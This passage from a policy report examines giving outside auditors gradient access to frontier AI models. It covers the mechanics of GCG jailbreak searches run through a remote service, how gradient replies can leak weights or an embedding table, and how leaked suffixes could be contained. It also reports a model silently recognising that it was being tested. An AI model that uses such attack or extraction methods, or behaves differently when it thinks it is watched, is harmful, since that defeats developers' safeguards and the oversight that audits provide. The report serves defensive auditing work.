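Summaries of the code differ on who should get this access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) applies the list to independent outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes it as a standard for in-house evaluators and calls for developers to give outsiders equivalent access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Only the highest includes gradients, and they suggest it for models with a large jump in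 capabilities.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 2026, also lets the European Commission require a provider to give it a model's weights, or the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The regulation doesn't list gradients among the types of access, but anyone who can run the model from its weights can compute them.

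Outside evaluators typically can't examine gradients, activations or weights, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that some evaluators do receive weights for high-stakes tests, but that they tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees.

The public can't always find out what access testers get. Tech Policy Press reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But the White House does not plan to publish its updated framework for voluntary testing, according to the Cato Institute (2026).

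Some testers would put other kinds of access first. Apollo Research tests for deception and worries that models behave better when they recognize a test. Its list of minimum access includes the model's unedited written reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safety measures, and activations, but not gradients. It cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 0.8 percent of the time, while its internal activity showed signs of unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5 percent of the time.

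### How a remote gradient service could work

Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" to describe access that lets auditors run any analysis they like through an API but not copy the weights. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model they have full access to, then submit the code to run on the real one.

For a GCG attack, the auditor would send a request, a suffix and a target string. The developer's server would run one forward and one backward pass and return information about which tokens to try. The auditor would then send 512 candidate suffixes, and the server would return the loss of each.

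The server could return more or less information at each step. The table gives the amounts for a 20-token suffix on a model like Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 numbers per embedding and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

| What the server returns | Amount per step | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient at each suffix position | 81,920 numbers | Run embedding attacks, if the server also accepts embeddings as input |
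| A score for every possible token swap | 640,000 numbers | Run GCG |
| Only the shortlists of promising tokens | 5,120 tokens | Run GCG without seeing any gradient values |
| Only the final success rate, after the server runs the whole search | One number per test | Learn how often the attack works |

A service could therefore support GCG without returning any gradients. The first option alone isn't enough for GCG, because the auditor would also need the model's embedding table to turn gradients into token scores.

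Developers could run such a service in a secure enclave, hardware that encrypts data in memory and gives outsiders a signed record of the software it is running. Trask and colleagues describe a pilot in which Google put the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave and outside organizations supplied private test prompts. Neither side could see what the other had supplied, and the enclave released only aggregate results. The pilot used ordinary benchmarks and did not include gradient attacks.

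*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a similar design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that does include input gradients. In a trial on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, the enclave added roughly a third to the running time when testers used tools that copy the model's internal activity, compared with the usual 5 to 7 percent. These tools read activity from forward passes, so a gradient service could have a different overhead. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used.

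*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but says developers still need to build and test the software that would give evaluators internal signals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes a gap between possible and existing secure auditing systems.

### What gradients reveal about the weights

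For a very simple model, one gradient reveals all the weights. If f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient with respect to x is (3, −2) for every input, and 3 and −2 are the model's only weights.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) extends this to networks with one layer of h hidden units. Under certain assumptions about the weights, the number of gradient queries an outsider needs to build an equivalent network grows in proportion to h log h. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) compares this with label-only replies, which require a number of queries that grows at least in proportion to d × h, where d is the number of inputs. If d and h are both 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 6,900 queries with gradients and a million with labels. Fewer queries are needed with gradients because each reply contains 1,000 numbers.

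This is weak evidence about large language models, which have many layers and billions of weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the 2018 method for exact recovery had not been implemented. The 2019 paper also extracts equally shallow networks from ordinary predictions, so withholding gradients didn't fully protect those networks.

A gradient service could more easily leak part of a language model, especially if it returned a score for every token. These scores are the embedding table multiplied by the gradient. If each embedding had only two numbers, every list of token scores would be a mixture of the same two lists, and an auditor could work out the embedding size from a few of them. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, the auditor would need about 4,096 sufficiently different lists. One GCG step returns 20 lists, so about 205 of the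 500 steps in a full run would in principle be enough to learn the embedding size and reconstruct the table up to an unknown linear transformation.

A limit on gradient queries strict enough to prevent this leak would therefore also stop a standard GCG run. Returning shortlists without scores would reveal much less. Output probabilities can leak similar information. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used them to infer details of a closed model's size and architecture.

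Casper and colleagues warn that it can be hard to tell which information is safe to share. A small subset of the weights may reveal little of value, while the products of weights and internal activity may allow someone to reconstruct the model. They suggest a process for developers to object to particular requests and resolve the dispute.

### Which attacks work outside the test

The main security concern is a suffix found on the exact target model. The suffix is ordinary text and doesn't have to transfer to another model, so it may work for every customer who uses that model. A universal suffix would be worse, since people could attach it to their own requests. Either suffix could still fail if the public version has a different system prompt, uses additional filters, or tokenizes the text differently.

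Optimized embeddings and attacks that change a model's internal activations are much less useful to an outsider than optimized text, because a normal chat service accepts only text. Developers could therefore allow embedding attacks with less risk of a leaked jailbreak, although the success of these attacks is weaker evidence of what customers can do.

Approved researchers sometimes leak models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) mentions Meta's LLaMA, which appeared in full on a file-sharing network in 2023 after Meta gave it to approved outside researchers.

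Suffixes are much easier to smuggle out than weights. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so a developer can protect the weights by limiting how much data leaves the server. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes up less than 40 bytes, and a person could copy it by hand.

Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of jailbreaks as high for testers who can query a model and medium for those who can only read its internals. These ratings come from expert workshops, and "high" means the attack would be much harder without that kind of access. The ratings don't measure how much risk gradient access adds for someone who can already send prompts.

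### Safeguards against a leaked attack

Rate limits are better at protecting the weights than at preventing a jailbreak from leaking. A standard GCG run needs up to 256,000 loss measurements, so a strict enough limit could stop an auditor from finding a suffix, but that would defeat the purpose of the audit. Once the auditor has found a suffix, anyone who has it can use it with a single query.

Logging makes a leaked attack easier to trace, though it doesn't stop a tester from leaking one. If a suffix appears online, the developer can look for it in the records, although a few changed tokens would make the match less certain. The logs also give the developer a copy of every successful attack to defend against.

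However, evaluators often want to keep their tests secret so that developers can't train models to pass them, and the European Commission can order a provider to turn off logging during its evaluations. One compromise would be to keep encrypted logs that a third party could open only after a suspected leak.

Delaying publication of test results gives the developer time to respond. This is more useful for closed models than for open ones because the developer of a closed model can update the only deployed copy. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreements on how testers disclose jailbreaks and a fixed end date for testers' access. But blocking one suffix doesn't remove the weakness it exploits, and another search may find a new suffix. A delay also doesn't stop a tester from leaking the attack on purpose.

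On-site testing makes the weights harder to steal. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Developers could also forbid personal devices, but they would have trouble preventing a tester from memorizing a 20-token jailbreak.

The most direct protection is to keep successful suffixes on the server. The auditor would submit the search program and receive success rates, while the developer would receive the suffixes and fix the weaknesses they exploit. The developer would still have to check the program's output, because ten success rates at 32 bits each could encode an entire suffix. If the rates were rounded to whole percentages, each would hold less than 7 bits, so encoding a suffix would take at least 45 rates. But the auditor couldn't study the attack closely or show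 it to anyone else, which would make the results harder to check.

Legal penalties would have to cover what technical controls miss. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditors, who sign confidentiality agreements and face legal rules on conflicts of interest. They think auditors of AI models under similar rules could be about as trustworthy as a developer's own employees, who may be more likely to take knowledge to a competitor because AI companies recruit from one another.

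The harm from a leaked suffix also depends on how easily people can already jailbreak the model. FAR.AI estimates that a universal jailbreak is cheap to find for Grok 4.5 and far more expensive to find for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A leaked suffix would therefore give attackers little against Grok 4.5 but save them much more against the other two. Auditors also learn the least from cheap attacks on those two models, so developers have the most to learn from gradient tests on them, even though a leak would do the most damage there.
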